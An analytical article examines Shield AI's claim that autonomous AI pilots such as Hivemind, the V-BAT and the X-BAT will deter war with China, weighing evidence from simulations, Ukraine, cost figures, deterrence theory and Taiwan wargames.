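# Shield AI's case that AI pilots will deter war, and the arms-race objection

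## What is Shield AI, and how does it say AI pilots will prevent war?

Shield AI is an American defence company that makes AI pilots, software that flies an aircraft and carries out a mission without a human at the controls, on board or remotely. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded it in 2015 with his brother Ryan Tseng and Andrew Reiter. According to Shield AI's *What We Do*, its mission is to protect service members and civilians with "intelligent systems". The company recently began calling itself just Shield. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* that the company had nearly 2,300 staff by November 2026 and that all of its end users were governments.

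Shield AI's leaders believe that AI pilots will decide future air combat, and that war with a major power, especially China, becomes less likely if the United States stays ahead in the technology. Their slogan is "the greatest victory requires no war". Arms control advocates and many people who work on AI safety believe nearly the opposite, that pursuing such a lead fuels an arms race and raises the risk of war. The two sides disagree about what the aircraft can do and how rivals react to each other's weapons.

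### Hivemind and the aircraft it flies

Shield AI calls its AI pilot Hivemind, after a video game that Brandon Tseng liked. He described the software's three parts, which the company calls perception, cognition and action, in a 2024 interview with The War Zone, *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI's Brandon Tseng*. Perception uses sensor data to estimate the aircraft's position, build a map and label what is in view, such as a door, a person or a missile system. Cognition works out what to do next, given the mission and what the other aircraft in the team are doing. Action moves the controls to carry out that choice.

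The military case for AI pilots rests on the software running on a computer inside the aircraft. A remotely piloted drone sends video to a ground station, waits for commands, and usually finds its position by GPS. An enemy can use electronic warfare to jam the radio link and to jam or fake the satellite signal. An AI pilot can keep flying the aircraft when both signals are gone.

Shield AI's first product was Nova, a quadcopter that flies into a building, maps it and looks for threats without anyone steering, a job Tseng knew from his own service. American special operations forces took it to the Middle East in 2018, according to The Next Web's *Shield AI raises $2 billion to scale its autonomous combat pilot Hivemind*. Hivemind has since moved to larger aircraft, including F-16 fighters in test flights and other companies' drones. Tseng told The War Zone that about 90% of the work carries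 over from one aircraft to the next. The F-16 took three years to prepare, and a small jet drone called the Firejet took 120 days. In May 2026, Shield AI (2026) said Hivemind could pilot 30 types of vehicle. All of these figures come from the company.

Shield AI also builds aircraft. Its V-BAT is a reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands vertically and stays up for about 13 hours. In a 2026 Masters of Scale podcast interview, *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, Tseng said the V-BAT costs about $1 million and does the job of a Predator or Reaper, the American drones of the Afghan war, which cost about $40 million. The comparison is fair for surveillance, where commanders get the same kind of video feed, but Predators and Reapers also fire missiles.

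The planned X-BAT is far more ambitious. It is a jet fighter that has no cockpit and needs no runway. When Shield AI (2025) unveiled it in October 2025, it promised a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles and missions from air combat to ground strikes. The Washington Times (2025) put the price at $27 million per aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet* (2025) reported that making it operational should cost about $1 billion, with 2028 as the target. The X-BAT has not flown yet. In early November 2026, chief executive Gary Steele was still promising a first flight before the end of the year. A month later, *X-BAT VTOL "Fighter" Drone Nears First Flight* (Newdick and Seck, 2026) reported that tethered tests were about to begin and that free flight would come in February or March 2027.

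### Two kinds of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would not be worth it. A state can deter by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to retaliate after an attack. For example, a state with nuclear weapons may be unable to stop an army from overrunning its ally, but it can threaten to destroy the invader's cities. Deterrence by denial leads the attacker to expect that it will fail on the battlefield, or lose more there than it would gain. Anti-ship missiles along a coast deter in this way.

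Tseng likes to compare AI pilots with nuclear weapons, but his reasoning is about denial. He wants a would-be invader to see how many drones are across the border or strait and reconsider "the cost of invasion", as he told Masters of Scale. He has applied this reasoning to Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022. In *Build Next-Gen Aircraft with Us*, Keith-Stewart (2025), an engineering director at Shield AI, similarly writes that the company builds weapons because adversaries act when they think the consequences are manageable, and deterrence exists to stop the spiral that could follow.

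This makes the argument depend more on performance than the nuclear comparison suggests. A swarm of drones will deter a general planning an invasion only if he believes it will work, and he may well doubt that, whereas nobody doubts that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city.

### The argument

Tseng starts from the claim that the United States has lost control of the air. In March 2021, Tseng (2021) wrote in *Defense Department Must Invest in the Right Kind of AI* that American drones that need GPS to navigate and a radio link to make decisions would be "cannon-fodder" against a technically advanced enemy. He wanted the Pentagon to end that dependence by the end of 2023. By September 2024, he had extended the argument to air power as a whole. Tseng (2024) argued in *Brandon Tseng's Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee on Fielding Technology* that Russia, China and Iran jam the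 signals that drones and guided weapons need, and that their surface-to-air missiles keep crewed fighters out. He told the committee that together these threats have "eliminated" American air superiority, which means enough control of the air to operate there without prohibitive interference from the enemy.

His best evidence came later, in the Masters of Scale interview, where he counted 40 Predators and Reapers shot down since October 2023, 26 by the Houthis in Yemen and 14 in the conflict with Iran. At his price of $40 million each, the lost aircraft were worth $1.6 billion, while the weapons that hit them cost around $1 million each or less. The losses are a strong argument against sending slow, expensive, remotely piloted aircraft near any enemy with missiles. They are much weaker evidence that the United States has lost air superiority altogether, because Predators and Reapers were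 never meant to win it.

AI pilots are supposed to repair the damage. In 2021 Tseng explained the idea by comparing them to self-driving cars, which must work in tunnels and during network outages, so they can't rely on a distant computer to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian. A drone with the same independence could continue its mission despite jamming. V-BATs have already done some of this in Ukraine.

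The software counters jamming, but it does not stop missiles. The company's answer to missiles is to make the drone cheap. Tseng told the House committee that it should cost less than the missile fired at it, so that the defender loses money on every shot. By his own later figures, the V-BAT roughly breaks even, since the drone and the weapon each cost about $1 million. The X-BAT costs $27 million, far more than the weapon, so it will have to rely on being hard to find and hit. Taking off without a runway helps it survive on the ground, because an enemy cannot strand it by bombing an airfield.

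Shield AI also argues for "affordable mass", meaning large numbers of aircraft cheap enough to lose, in place of a few expensive ones. If every drone needed its own pilot, a million drones would need a million pilots, more than any air force will ever train. A swarm removes this limit because its drones coordinate with each other and don't each need a pilot. Tseng calls this "decoupling military power from manpower". He told The War Zone that one person could command a hundred aircraft, a thousand, "maybe ten thousand". In the House statement, he wrote that a single person would soon command thousands, and a few paragraphs later that a team of four could command "thousands to millions".

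In the same statement, he wrote that a military with a budget of $25 billion that uses cheap drones and autonomy well will be able to decimate one that spends $800 billion and has neither. In his view, autonomy matters more than stealth or GPS satellites did, and it will change armed forces as aircraft carriers changed navies built around battleships.

One reason for caution is that the written statement contains no war game or calculation to support the two budgets. Another is that the losing military in the example has no drones or autonomy, which is true of no great power today, least of all the United States. The demonstrations were also much smaller than the forecasts. The team that Shield AI was preparing to deliver in 2024 had four V-BATs, and up to about 30 had flown together in simulation. Tseng said the algorithms could handle more, and that the real constraint was launching and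 supporting so many aircraft at once. He may be right, but a better AI pilot does not remove those burdens, which fall on people and equipment.

Tseng expects every modern military to announce a force of a million drones within five years. A million V-BATs at $1 million apiece would cost a trillion dollars, more than the whole budget of the larger military in his example. A force of that size would therefore have to be mostly much cheaper aircraft, probably one-way attack drones that destroy themselves on the target. Tseng told Masters of Scale that two engineers can now build an AI pilot for such a drone in under two weeks, work that four years earlier would have taken 150 engineers 18 months. But a short-range drone that flies once does a very different job from a jet with a range of 2,000 miles, and the argument does not keep the two separate.

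The last part of Shield AI's case is competition with China, which it has described in urgent terms from the beginning. In 2021 Tseng noted that the United States spent almost three times as much on its military as China did, but he also cited a warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a panel of experts, that China could overtake America in AI within a decade. He concluded that money alone would not keep America ahead. At a Senate forum on AI and national security in December 2023, he described China as "running fast" and added that Chinese media were comparing their country's AI pilots with Shield AI's (Tseng, 2023, *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*). He likened the contest to the race for the atomic bomb, which America had to win.

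The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a lasting lead. The United States won the race to build one in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

By 2026 he was making a subtler argument, telling Masters of Scale that America still leads in AI, autonomy and software, but that the rate of innovation matters more than being first, and China's is faster. He admitted that it is "really hard to tell" where China stands, because its military industry is deliberately opaque, and he based his claim about China's speed partly on classified data that outsiders cannot check. He fears the end of American military dominance, which he regards as the foundation of 75 years of growth and relative order.

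His example of the two budgets makes this harder to argue. If $25 billion of drones can beat $800 billion of other military spending, then many countries can afford a dangerous military, and any country will find it difficult to keep a lead in the technology.

### How the claim has grown

Tseng's claims have grown over time. In October 2023, when the company announced a funding round, GovConWire quoted him calling intelligent, affordable mass "the most important non-nuclear deterrent for the next 30 years". Two months later, in the Senate statement, he dropped the exception for nuclear weapons, saying AI pilots would be the "greatest military deterrent of our generation", with effects not seen since America acquired the bomb. In the 2026 interview with Masters of Scale, he restored the exception but lengthened the timeframe, calling AI and autonomy "the most strategic conventional deterrent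 technology for the next 100 years".

The forecast thus grew from thirty years to a hundred in less than three years. Drones spread quickly on the battlefield in that time, which could justify more confidence that they matter, but it is hard to see what could justify a forecast for a century. In the interview, Tseng argued that adversaries have built anti-ship missiles that outrange the aircraft carrier, which he sees as today's main conventional deterrent. That is an argument about the weakness of carriers, but it also shows that rivals find ways to counter a dominant weapon, and he gave no reason why they would fail to counter drones.

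Shield AI's account of what deters war has also changed. In 2023 it was affordable mass. When the company launched its new X-BAT jet in 2025, it quoted Tseng as saying that "airpower without runways is the holy grail of deterrence". In the House statement, the great conventional deterrent that America had lost was air superiority, and in the podcast it was the carrier strike group. These ideas are more or less compatible, but they leave several answers to the question of exactly which capability would stop which attack.

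Tseng founded Shield AI on the idea that AI should command every military asset by 2035. He now says it may take until 2040 or 2045.

### What the company stands to gain

Shield AI sells AI pilots, which its president tells Congress the country must buy. In March 2026 the company announced that it was raising $2 billion at a valuation of $12.7 billion, up from $2.7 billion in October 2023 (Shield AI, 2026). It was projecting revenue of more than $540 million for the year (Mathews, 2026), so investors were paying roughly 23 times expected sales. That price makes sense only if governments eventually buy far more AI pilots than they do now. In November the valuation reached $28.8 billion, in a funding round that goes ahead only if Shield AI completes its purchase of the radar maker Echodyne.

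In his Senate statement, Tseng asked for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for AI used in national security, and for stable funding. He praised the national security exemptions in that autumn's executive order on AI and wanted Congress to write similar ones into law. He also asked that the Pentagon budget for autonomy software from the start of every programme, as it does for an engine. He accepted the Pentagon's rules on autonomy, and he says that the decision to use lethal force must remain with humans.

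In the House statement Tseng went further. He wrote that software budgets "must be increased" and that within three years a quarter of the Pentagon's spending on research, operations and acquisition should move to a new purchasing system, under which the Pentagon would pay for solved problems and judge them mainly by value instead of cost. He also backed a clause in that year's defence bill that would favour buying an aircraft's autonomy software separately from the aircraft. This would be especially useful to Shield AI, which wants Hivemind on every manufacturer's jets. In 2021 Tseng had stressed that the defence budget was already large enough and only needed redirecting. He still wants most of the money to come from older weapons, but the sums he proposes have grown as the company has.

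Some of the money has since arrived. In June 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract for its software on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US Air Force's programme for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In October, according to Shield AI (2026), the Navy added $150 million to its agreement on the X-BAT, bringing total company and government investment in the jet to $400 million. Foreign governments matter even more to the business. Tseng told Masters of Scale that about two-thirds of the previous year's revenue came from abroad.

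None of this shows that he is wrong or insincere. He settled on the idea in 2015, when there was hardly any money in it. Peter Levine, a venture capitalist who backed the company early and sits on its board, used to joke to business students that it was the dumbest idea he had ever invested in.

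## Would AI pilots be decisive in air combat?

For Shield AI to be right about future wars, AI pilots have to beat human pilots, keep working when an enemy jams them, and fly in large numbers at a price that makes losses bearable. The evidence is strongest on jamming. The evidence on air combat itself comes almost entirely from simulations and tests.

### The simulated dogfights of 2020

The most famous test was the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. A dogfight is a duel between fighters at close range. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that DARPA wanted to find out whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Over three days, AI pilots from competing teams fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then flew five rounds against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger.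 Software from Heron Systems, a small company, won all five, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. Banger never fired a shot. Shield AI bought Heron the following year and built its work into Hivemind.

The simulation favoured the software in several ways. The most important was that the AI had perfect information about both aircraft, as Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reported. In a real fight, a pilot has to work out where the enemy is from radar, cameras and eyesight, while the enemy tries to confuse all of them. The human pilot also had to use an unfamiliar virtual-reality headset and joystick. GTRI, a Georgia research institute whose own AI took part, accepted that the result might have been different in the pilots' usual setting.

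Heron's software tended to fly straight at its opponent and shoot head-on. Pilots watching the contest pointed out that real training rules forbid this because the aircraft might collide, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. A simulated collision kills no one and destroys no aircraft. But some of this advantage would carry over to war, since an air force might well accept the risk of a collision if nobody were on board.

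Five rounds against one person are also a small sample. A pilot with a 55% chance of winning each round would win five in a row about one time in twenty. Heron's record against the other AI pilots is more informative because it is much longer. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* put it at 213 kills and 16 deaths, or about 93% in Heron's favour, which is dominant but far from unbeatable. DARPA officials said during the broadcast that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

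### From simulation to a real F-16

Hivemind next flew a real jet, the X-62A, which is an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. It first flew the jet in dogfighting manoeuvres in 2022. Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that the pilot on board would push a button, take his hands off the controls and let the aircraft do everything. In 2023 the X-62A, under AI control, flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA called a world first in *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024). The Secretary of the Air Force flew in the AI-piloted jet in May 2024.

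These flights showed that an AI pilot can handle a real fighter close to another one, which many pilots had doubted. DARPA gave no score when it announced the contest, so the flights did not settle whether the AI or the human pilot fights better. Shield AI was one of five industry partners that AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, lists for the programme. Tseng acknowledged that other providers' AI had also flown the jet, though he said only his company was chosen to continue.

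Tseng's boldest claim about air combat is hard to reconcile with this record. "We win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot," he told The War Zone in 2024, adding that this was the worst it would ever be. He did not say who the opponents were, what weapons they had or how the fights began. It takes about 3,000 straight wins to show with 95% confidence that a pilot loses less than one fight in a thousand. Nobody has flown thousands of live dogfights in the X-62A, so the figure almost certainly comes from simulation. It may be accurate there, but the pilot could not win at that rate against an enemy whose AI pilots were about as good, and Shield AI itself warns that China is building AI pilots.

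Dogfights are also a small part of modern air combat. Fighters try to find each other from far away and fire missiles before they come within sight, so sensors, jamming and missile range matter more than quick reflexes. Hivemind has begun flying in simulated fights of this kind. In June 2025 it was flying an MQ-20 Avenger, a large jet drone, when the aircraft scored its first simulated air-to-air kill, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026). In a Navy exercise, two autonomous BQM-177A target drones, a type that Hivemind has flown, guarded patrol areas against two simulated enemies, with a virtual F/A-18 leading the mission (NAVAIR, 2026). Such exercises are good tests of whether aircraft can divide up a task, but the simulated enemies behave only as the designers expect.

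### What the Air Force is buying

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is the clearest sign of how far a demanding customer trusts this software. Hivemind first flew one of the programme's jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in February 2026. The flight's modest goals were to show that the software worked with the aircraft, could take new instructions mid-mission and could perform what Shield AI calls "initial operational behaviors" (*Hivemind Successfully Completes First CCA Flight Test Aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A Aircraft*, 2026).

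Shield AI says Hivemind flew several of the jets together on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The jets also carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, a first for the programme, according to Stassis (2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Going from a first flight to group tactics in eight months is impressive and supports Shield AI's claim that its software moves easily between aircraft. A few weeks later, the programme's other jet, the General Atomics YFQ-42A, launched a real AIM-120 missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

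The Air Force has not yet decided that Hivemind is the best AI pilot. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, Shield AI's production contract makes it one of six approved suppliers. The Air Force is also paying Shield AI, Anduril and RTX Collins to compete for the main role, and the winner should be known by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its crews a combat capability they need. This is a sensible way to buy a technology whose value in combat is still unknown.

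The planned numbers are also far below a million drones. The Air Force wants more than 150 of these jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. It calls them semi-autonomous and plans to fly them with crewed fighters, so it is buying AI pilots to support its human ones.

### The V-BAT in Ukraine

Shield AI's technology has met a capable enemy in Ukraine. Ryan Tseng, Brandon's brother, said at a Washington think tank in June 2025 that the aircraft the company sent early in the war failed because they could not cope with electronic warfare (CSIS, *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD*, 2025). He said the company then gave the V-BAT the kind of navigation it had developed for its indoor quadcopter, which also had to fly without reliable GPS or radio because it operated inside concrete buildings.

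The second attempt, in 2024, also began badly. The Ukrainians had told the engineers that Ukrainian jammers, which protect against Russian attacks, would block GPS from about 200 feet up, so the V-BAT was supposed to start with GPS and switch to another navigation method at that height. It lost the signal at about two feet, turned the wrong way and flew some 60 kilometres while team members chased it with a laptop. They found it circling and landed it in a field of sunflowers.

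The engineers changed the software within 24 hours, and the mission then succeeded. By June 2025 V-BATs had flown more than 170 sorties in Ukraine, all without GPS. In the most valuable sortie Ryan Tseng described, a V-BAT deep in Russian-held territory located an SA-11, an air-defence system he valued at $100 million. The coordinates were accurate enough for the Ukrainians to destroy it.

This is the best evidence in Shield AI's case. It shows that a drone can do useful work where jamming would have defeated an ordinary one, and the SA-11 is the kind of weapon that keeps crewed aircraft away. However, the V-BAT only spotted the target, and something else had to strike it. The sortie count also comes from the company, and it doesn't show how many aircraft were lost or how many flights found anything.

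It is also uncertain how well the success would transfer to the Pacific. One way to navigate without GPS is to compare a camera's view of the ground with a map. Ryan Tseng said this works in only one of about eight important conditions, and fails in cloud, at night and over the ocean. Shield AI therefore combines it with other instruments, including thermal cameras, star-tracking cameras, and sensors that measure the aircraft's motion or Earth's magnetic field. A war over Taiwan would be fought largely above water, where the ground camera would be of little use.

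The 24-hour repair is encouraging for a long war, but less so for a short one, in which the first day's flights may matter most and a wrong assumption about jamming could waste them. American rules also slow software updates. Ryan Tseng said that changing flight software in some US programmes can take most of a year, and he doubted that forces that had never practised quick updates could make them in an emergency.

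He has since said that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts, in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, published in June 2026. That would be a strong result if it held across many launches under heavy jamming, but a hit rate means little without knowing how many weapons were launched, whether the targets were moving, and how often the same weapons hit without Hivemind. An independent count would have to include weapons that failed before they got near a target, which are easy to leave out.

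### How much cheaper is a V-BAT?

Shield AI's case for cheap drones begins with the loss of expensive ones. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (August 2026), Brandon Tseng wrote that roughly 50 Predators had been lost since 2023, ten more than the count he gave on a podcast.

Tseng's price of $40 million for a Reaper is on the high side. Gregory Allen, who hosted the CSIS event, put it at $25 million. By these figures, a Reaper costs 25 to 40 times as much as a V-BAT. But Allen estimates that a Reaper can stay up for 24 to 36 hours, against about 12 for the V-BAT, so it takes two or three V-BAT flights to keep watch for as long as one Reaper. If each of those flights needs its own aircraft, the ratio falls to between 8 and 20. Tseng's own estimate is in that range, as he says the V-BAT did the Predator's missions at "10 times better overall cost".

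Even that leaves out the Reaper's weapons, heavier sensors and greater speed. When a V-BAT finds a target, the cost of destroying it includes a separate weapon and whatever launches it, and the weapon takes time to arrive.

The comparison also depends on how often each aircraft is lost. If a $25 million Reaper is shot down once in 1,000 flights, losses average $25,000 a flight, the same as for a $1 million V-BAT lost once in 40 flights. In safe skies, where Reapers are rarely lost, the V-BAT could easily cost more per flight if it crashes often. Over territory with good air defences, the V-BAT is probably much cheaper, because Reapers don't survive there for long. Shield AI is right that the United States needs something cheaper for those places, but we can't tell from price alone how much cheaper the V-BAT is in use.

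### Why a million drones have not won the war

The war in Ukraine also tests the idea that numbers alone will be decisive. At the CSIS event, Allen said Ukraine aims to build well over a million and a half drones a year. Ryan Tseng called the number staggering but said that "these lines don't really move" and that neither side has won.

Allen objected that the drones had clearly had an effect, since Russia had suffered over a million dead and wounded and Ukraine had not fallen. Ryan Tseng agreed. He explained that an army can't fire a million and a half drones into a large country without knowing where the targets are, and that both sides struggle to see far behind the front.

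That explanation is plausible, though it also helps to sell a reconnaissance drone, and his brother has said much the same. In the August 2026 interview, Brandon Tseng estimated that American forces watch less than 10% of the important terrain in a war zone in a 24-hour period. He recalled that the United States had air superiority and precise weapons in the Gulf War of 1991 and still struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. If finding targets is the bottleneck, another hundred thousand drones will help a military little until it has better ways to aim them. The other reason for the stalemate is that Russia has drones too. With so many drones on both sides, either army takes heavy losses when it advances, which helps a defender but does not amount to control of the air.

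Swarms might make better use of large numbers of drones, but they have hardly begun to appear in war. Ryan Tseng said engineers have had to spend much of their effort on replacing GPS so that drones can locate themselves. Chinese light shows that fly 10,000 drones at once are poor evidence of a military swarm, because those drones have GPS and follow a programme written in advance. In battle, a hundred drones that can barely communicate would have to track each other and choose their actions. Tseng expected good substitutes for GPS "pretty quickly", after which large teams should become much easier to build.

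### The X-BAT

The X-BAT is Shield AI's attempt to put an AI pilot in an aircraft that can win control of the air. It is about half the size of an F-35, according to *Shield AI Reveals First Full-Scale Prototype X-BAT VTOL Fighter Drone* (Greet, 2026). Its engine is in the same class as the F-16's and produces around 29,000 pounds of thrust. Brandon Tseng says most CCAs have engines that produce roughly 3,000. He says the X-BAT will carry as much in its internal weapons bay as an F-35 and fight without a crewed aircraft nearby.

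The X-BAT's design addresses a real weakness of aircraft that depend on runways. Tseng says the United States lost billions of dollars' worth of aircraft parked on runways in the first days of the conflict with Iran, and Taiwan has only a few runways, all easy to find. The X-BAT stands on its tail and takes off straight up, so it could operate from a ship, an island or bare ground and move every 15 to 30 minutes.

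An aircraft that takes off on its engine's thrust alone must weigh less than that thrust, so the X-BAT's structure, fuel and weapons must together weigh under 29,000 pounds. An F-16 can be heavier because its wings help lift it off the runway. Shield AI has promised long range and a fighter's weapons within the X-BAT's weight limit, and only flight tests can show whether it can deliver both at once. The fuel and missiles also have to reach all those islands and patches of ground.

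In early December 2026 Shield AI was still running the engine at its test site in Kansas, and Tseng told Newdick and Seck that he would be happy if the first flight got two inches off the ground. The hardest part comes later, when the aircraft must tip from vertical to forward flight and back again to land. The company plans to test different versions in 2027 and 2028 and hopes for an early operational capability in 2029. Other aircraft have taken off from their tails before, including the Ryan X-13 in the 1950s, which also started with tethered tests but never led to a combat aircraft.

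### A later date for the revolution

Brandon Tseng has moved his forecast for autonomy across the military from 2035 to between 2040 and 2045. He blames slow procurement and investors who took years to persuade. That is surely part of the reason, since 53 of the first 55 investors the company met turned it down. But his brother's account of the struggle to replace GPS suggests that the engineering was also harder than expected.

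The new dates at least fit better with what the Pentagon is buying. They also mean if China attacked Taiwan in the next few years, AI pilots would probably have a supporting role, finding targets and flying beside crewed fighters, while older aircraft, ships and missiles did most of the fighting.

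## Would an American lead in autonomy deter China?

Deterrence has already failed if AI pilots are fighting an air battle. A good weapon does not deter an enemy that has not heard of it, doubts that it works, or wants its objective enough to fight anyway. So even if Shield AI is right about air combat, it still has to show that AI pilots would make China less likely to attack.

### When does an attack pay?

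Suppose an attacker thinks it has a chance p of winning something it values at V, and expects the war to cost C whether it wins or loses. Attacking is worthwhile if p × V is greater than C. If, purely for illustration, p = 0.7, V = 100 and C = 50, the expected gain is 70 − 50 = 20, so the attacker goes to war. If drones cut the chance of success to 0.5 and raise the cost to 70, the expected gain becomes 50 − 70 = −20, so it doesn't. Either change alone would only have reduced the expected gain to zero.

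The attacker supplies all of these numbers. If Chinese commanders are sure they can jam the drones, they will keep using the first set of figures. If they are unsure, they will weigh the two outcomes using q, the probability they give to facing drones that work. Their expected gain is then 20 − 40q, which is negative only if q is more than a half.

To be deterred, China's leaders must also expect the United States to fight. If they see a 70% chance that it will, and a 70% chance that its drones work if it does, q is only 49% and attacking is still barely worthwhile. Better software doesn't reduce doubt about whether America would fight. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, note that Joe Biden repeatedly said America would come to Taiwan's aid, while Donald Trump has been more equivocal.

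An American lead also doesn't change how much Beijing wants Taiwan. If V is 200 instead of 100, attacking yields a gain of 30 even against working drones. The model also assumes that China loses nothing by not attacking. But Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose Taiwan for good might choose a war they expected to go badly.

Software is a difficult deterrent to use because its abilities are hard to show. Anyone can see an aircraft carrier off the coast, but a satellite that counts drones on the ground can't tell whether they will find their way without GPS. The United States could fly them through heavy jamming in front of observers, but a convincing demonstration might also help China work out how to beat them. The most persuasive evidence is probably a record in a real war, such as the V-BAT's flights in Ukraine, which Chinese officers can't easily dismiss as a staged test.

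### Would drones have stopped the invasion of Ukraine?

Brandon Tseng's main example of deterrence is a counterfactual about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He told Masters of Scale that if Ukraine had massed a few hundred thousand drones along the frontier shortly beforehand, "I promise you that Putin would not have invaded."

The fighting since then gives him some support. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that drones let Ukraine's defenders quickly spot an attacking force and concentrate their fire on it, which makes the losses from advancing too heavy to accept. If Russia's generals had foreseen this, they would have thought hard before sending long columns of vehicles towards Kyiv.

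But he would have had to foresee it. Russia's leaders had been fighting Ukraine's army in the Donbas for eight years and still expected Ukraine to collapse within days, so they could easily have misjudged its drones too. In February 2022 small drones had not yet stopped a large army in any war, and the most recent lesson, from Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020, was that drones help the attacker.

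Russia's conduct after 2022 also counts against the promise. Ukraine now makes about 200,000 drones a month, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell, so the force Tseng imagines is a month or two of current production. Russia kept attacking for years in the face of drones on that scale. This doesn't prove that Putin would have invaded if Ukraine had already had them, because leaders sometimes continue wars they would never have started rather than admit defeat. But it does suggest that he values Ukraine very highly and tolerates enormous losses.

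A large drone force might well have made Russia hesitate, but Tseng has no grounds to be certain of it. His argument is stronger for the future than for 2022, because China has now seen what drones do to an advancing army.

### Do machines show resolve?

Scholars of deterrence have long held that a threat is more believable when making it involves some sacrifice or risk. Stationing soldiers in the path of an invasion makes a threat more believable because their government would find it hard to stay out of a war that had killed them. A government that sends only machines risks much less, so its enemy may suspect that it is bluffing. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that having someone on board would have made a big difference.

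Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes the theory. Zegart (2014) suggested that cheap signals made possible by drones might coerce better than costly ones such as ground troops. She reasons that a country losing no pilots can keep fighting for a long time, so its threat to continue is easy to believe. To test this, she surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017, and they found costly signals less credible than the theory assumes. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she studied next-generation drones that are essentially fighter jets without pilots, so her work bears directly on aircraft like the X-BAT.

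Zegart's conclusion applies poorly to China, though. It is about a state with armed drones threatening a state that has none, and China has a great many. The officers surveyed were also students at American military colleges, which mostly take people from friendly countries, and they answered a questionnaire with nothing at stake.

Autonomous weapons probably make America's threat to start fighting for Taiwan more credible, and its threat to keep fighting after heavy losses less credible. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, a paper on crisis diplomacy, argues that such weapons let leaders use force while losing fewer lives, spending less money and taking less political risk. But Beijing would still know little about whether America would carry on after losing a ship with several thousand people aboard. Taiwan's own threats have less of this problem, because nobody doubts that a country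 under invasion has a reason to use its weapons.

### What the Taiwan wargames found

The result most favourable to drones comes from 2020, when RAND, an American research institute, and a US Air Force planning office simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. David Ochmanek of RAND later said that swarms sharing data by laser had been essential to an American victory, according to Asia Times (2022). He thought American and allied forces might have only a week to ten days to defeat the invasion. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* described the drones as fairly cheap and highly autonomous.

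In a RAND report from the same year, hundreds of such drones guide long-range missiles to the Chinese fleet. This supports Shield AI's case, because the V-BAT already finds targets under jamming. But the report supports using hundreds of drones with missiles, far fewer than the millions of drones that Tseng expects to replace the aircraft carrier as a deterrent.

CNAS was less optimistic. Its researchers studied the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, built a dataset of military drone transfers since 1995, and ran a tabletop exercise to develop tactics for a war over Taiwan. They concluded that drones alone would not win such a war, and that China was better placed to use them because it already had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap ones. American drones would have to fly much further, which makes them more expensive. The researchers suggested considering whether to store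 short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan in peacetime, since delivering them once a war had begun would be very risky.

In 2026, Pettyjohn and Campbell, also at CNAS, set out how Taiwan might defend itself with tens of thousands of drones, even if America stayed out. They explicitly present the plan as deterrence by denial. Long-range attack drones, drone boats and underwater drones would hit the invasion fleet from 80 kilometres out, and mines and shorter-range drones would take over as it neared the beaches.

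They estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would damage about ten ships, while the drones alone would hit only two or three. The drones would therefore depend heavily on other weapons. China's navy has more than 140 major surface warships, and damaging 140 would take around fourteen such raids, or 1,400 drones and 700 missiles, if every raid did equally well. Taiwan would not need to hit them all, because losing even a few transports early would hurt an invasion. By one estimate, China's navy can carry only 19,000 troops across the strait in one trip, while the Allies landed 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. The damage figures are calculated from assumed hit rates, and no wargame has tested them.

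Most wargames reveal little about deterrence because they begin with the invasion. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) describes one that began earlier. In November 2025, former American officials, scholars and industry experts spent two days playing out a crisis over Taiwan, with one team as China, one as the United States and a third running the game. The American team sent long-range, AI-controlled underwater drones to the area at the outset to show resolve and discourage escalation, but the Chinese team did not change its plans.

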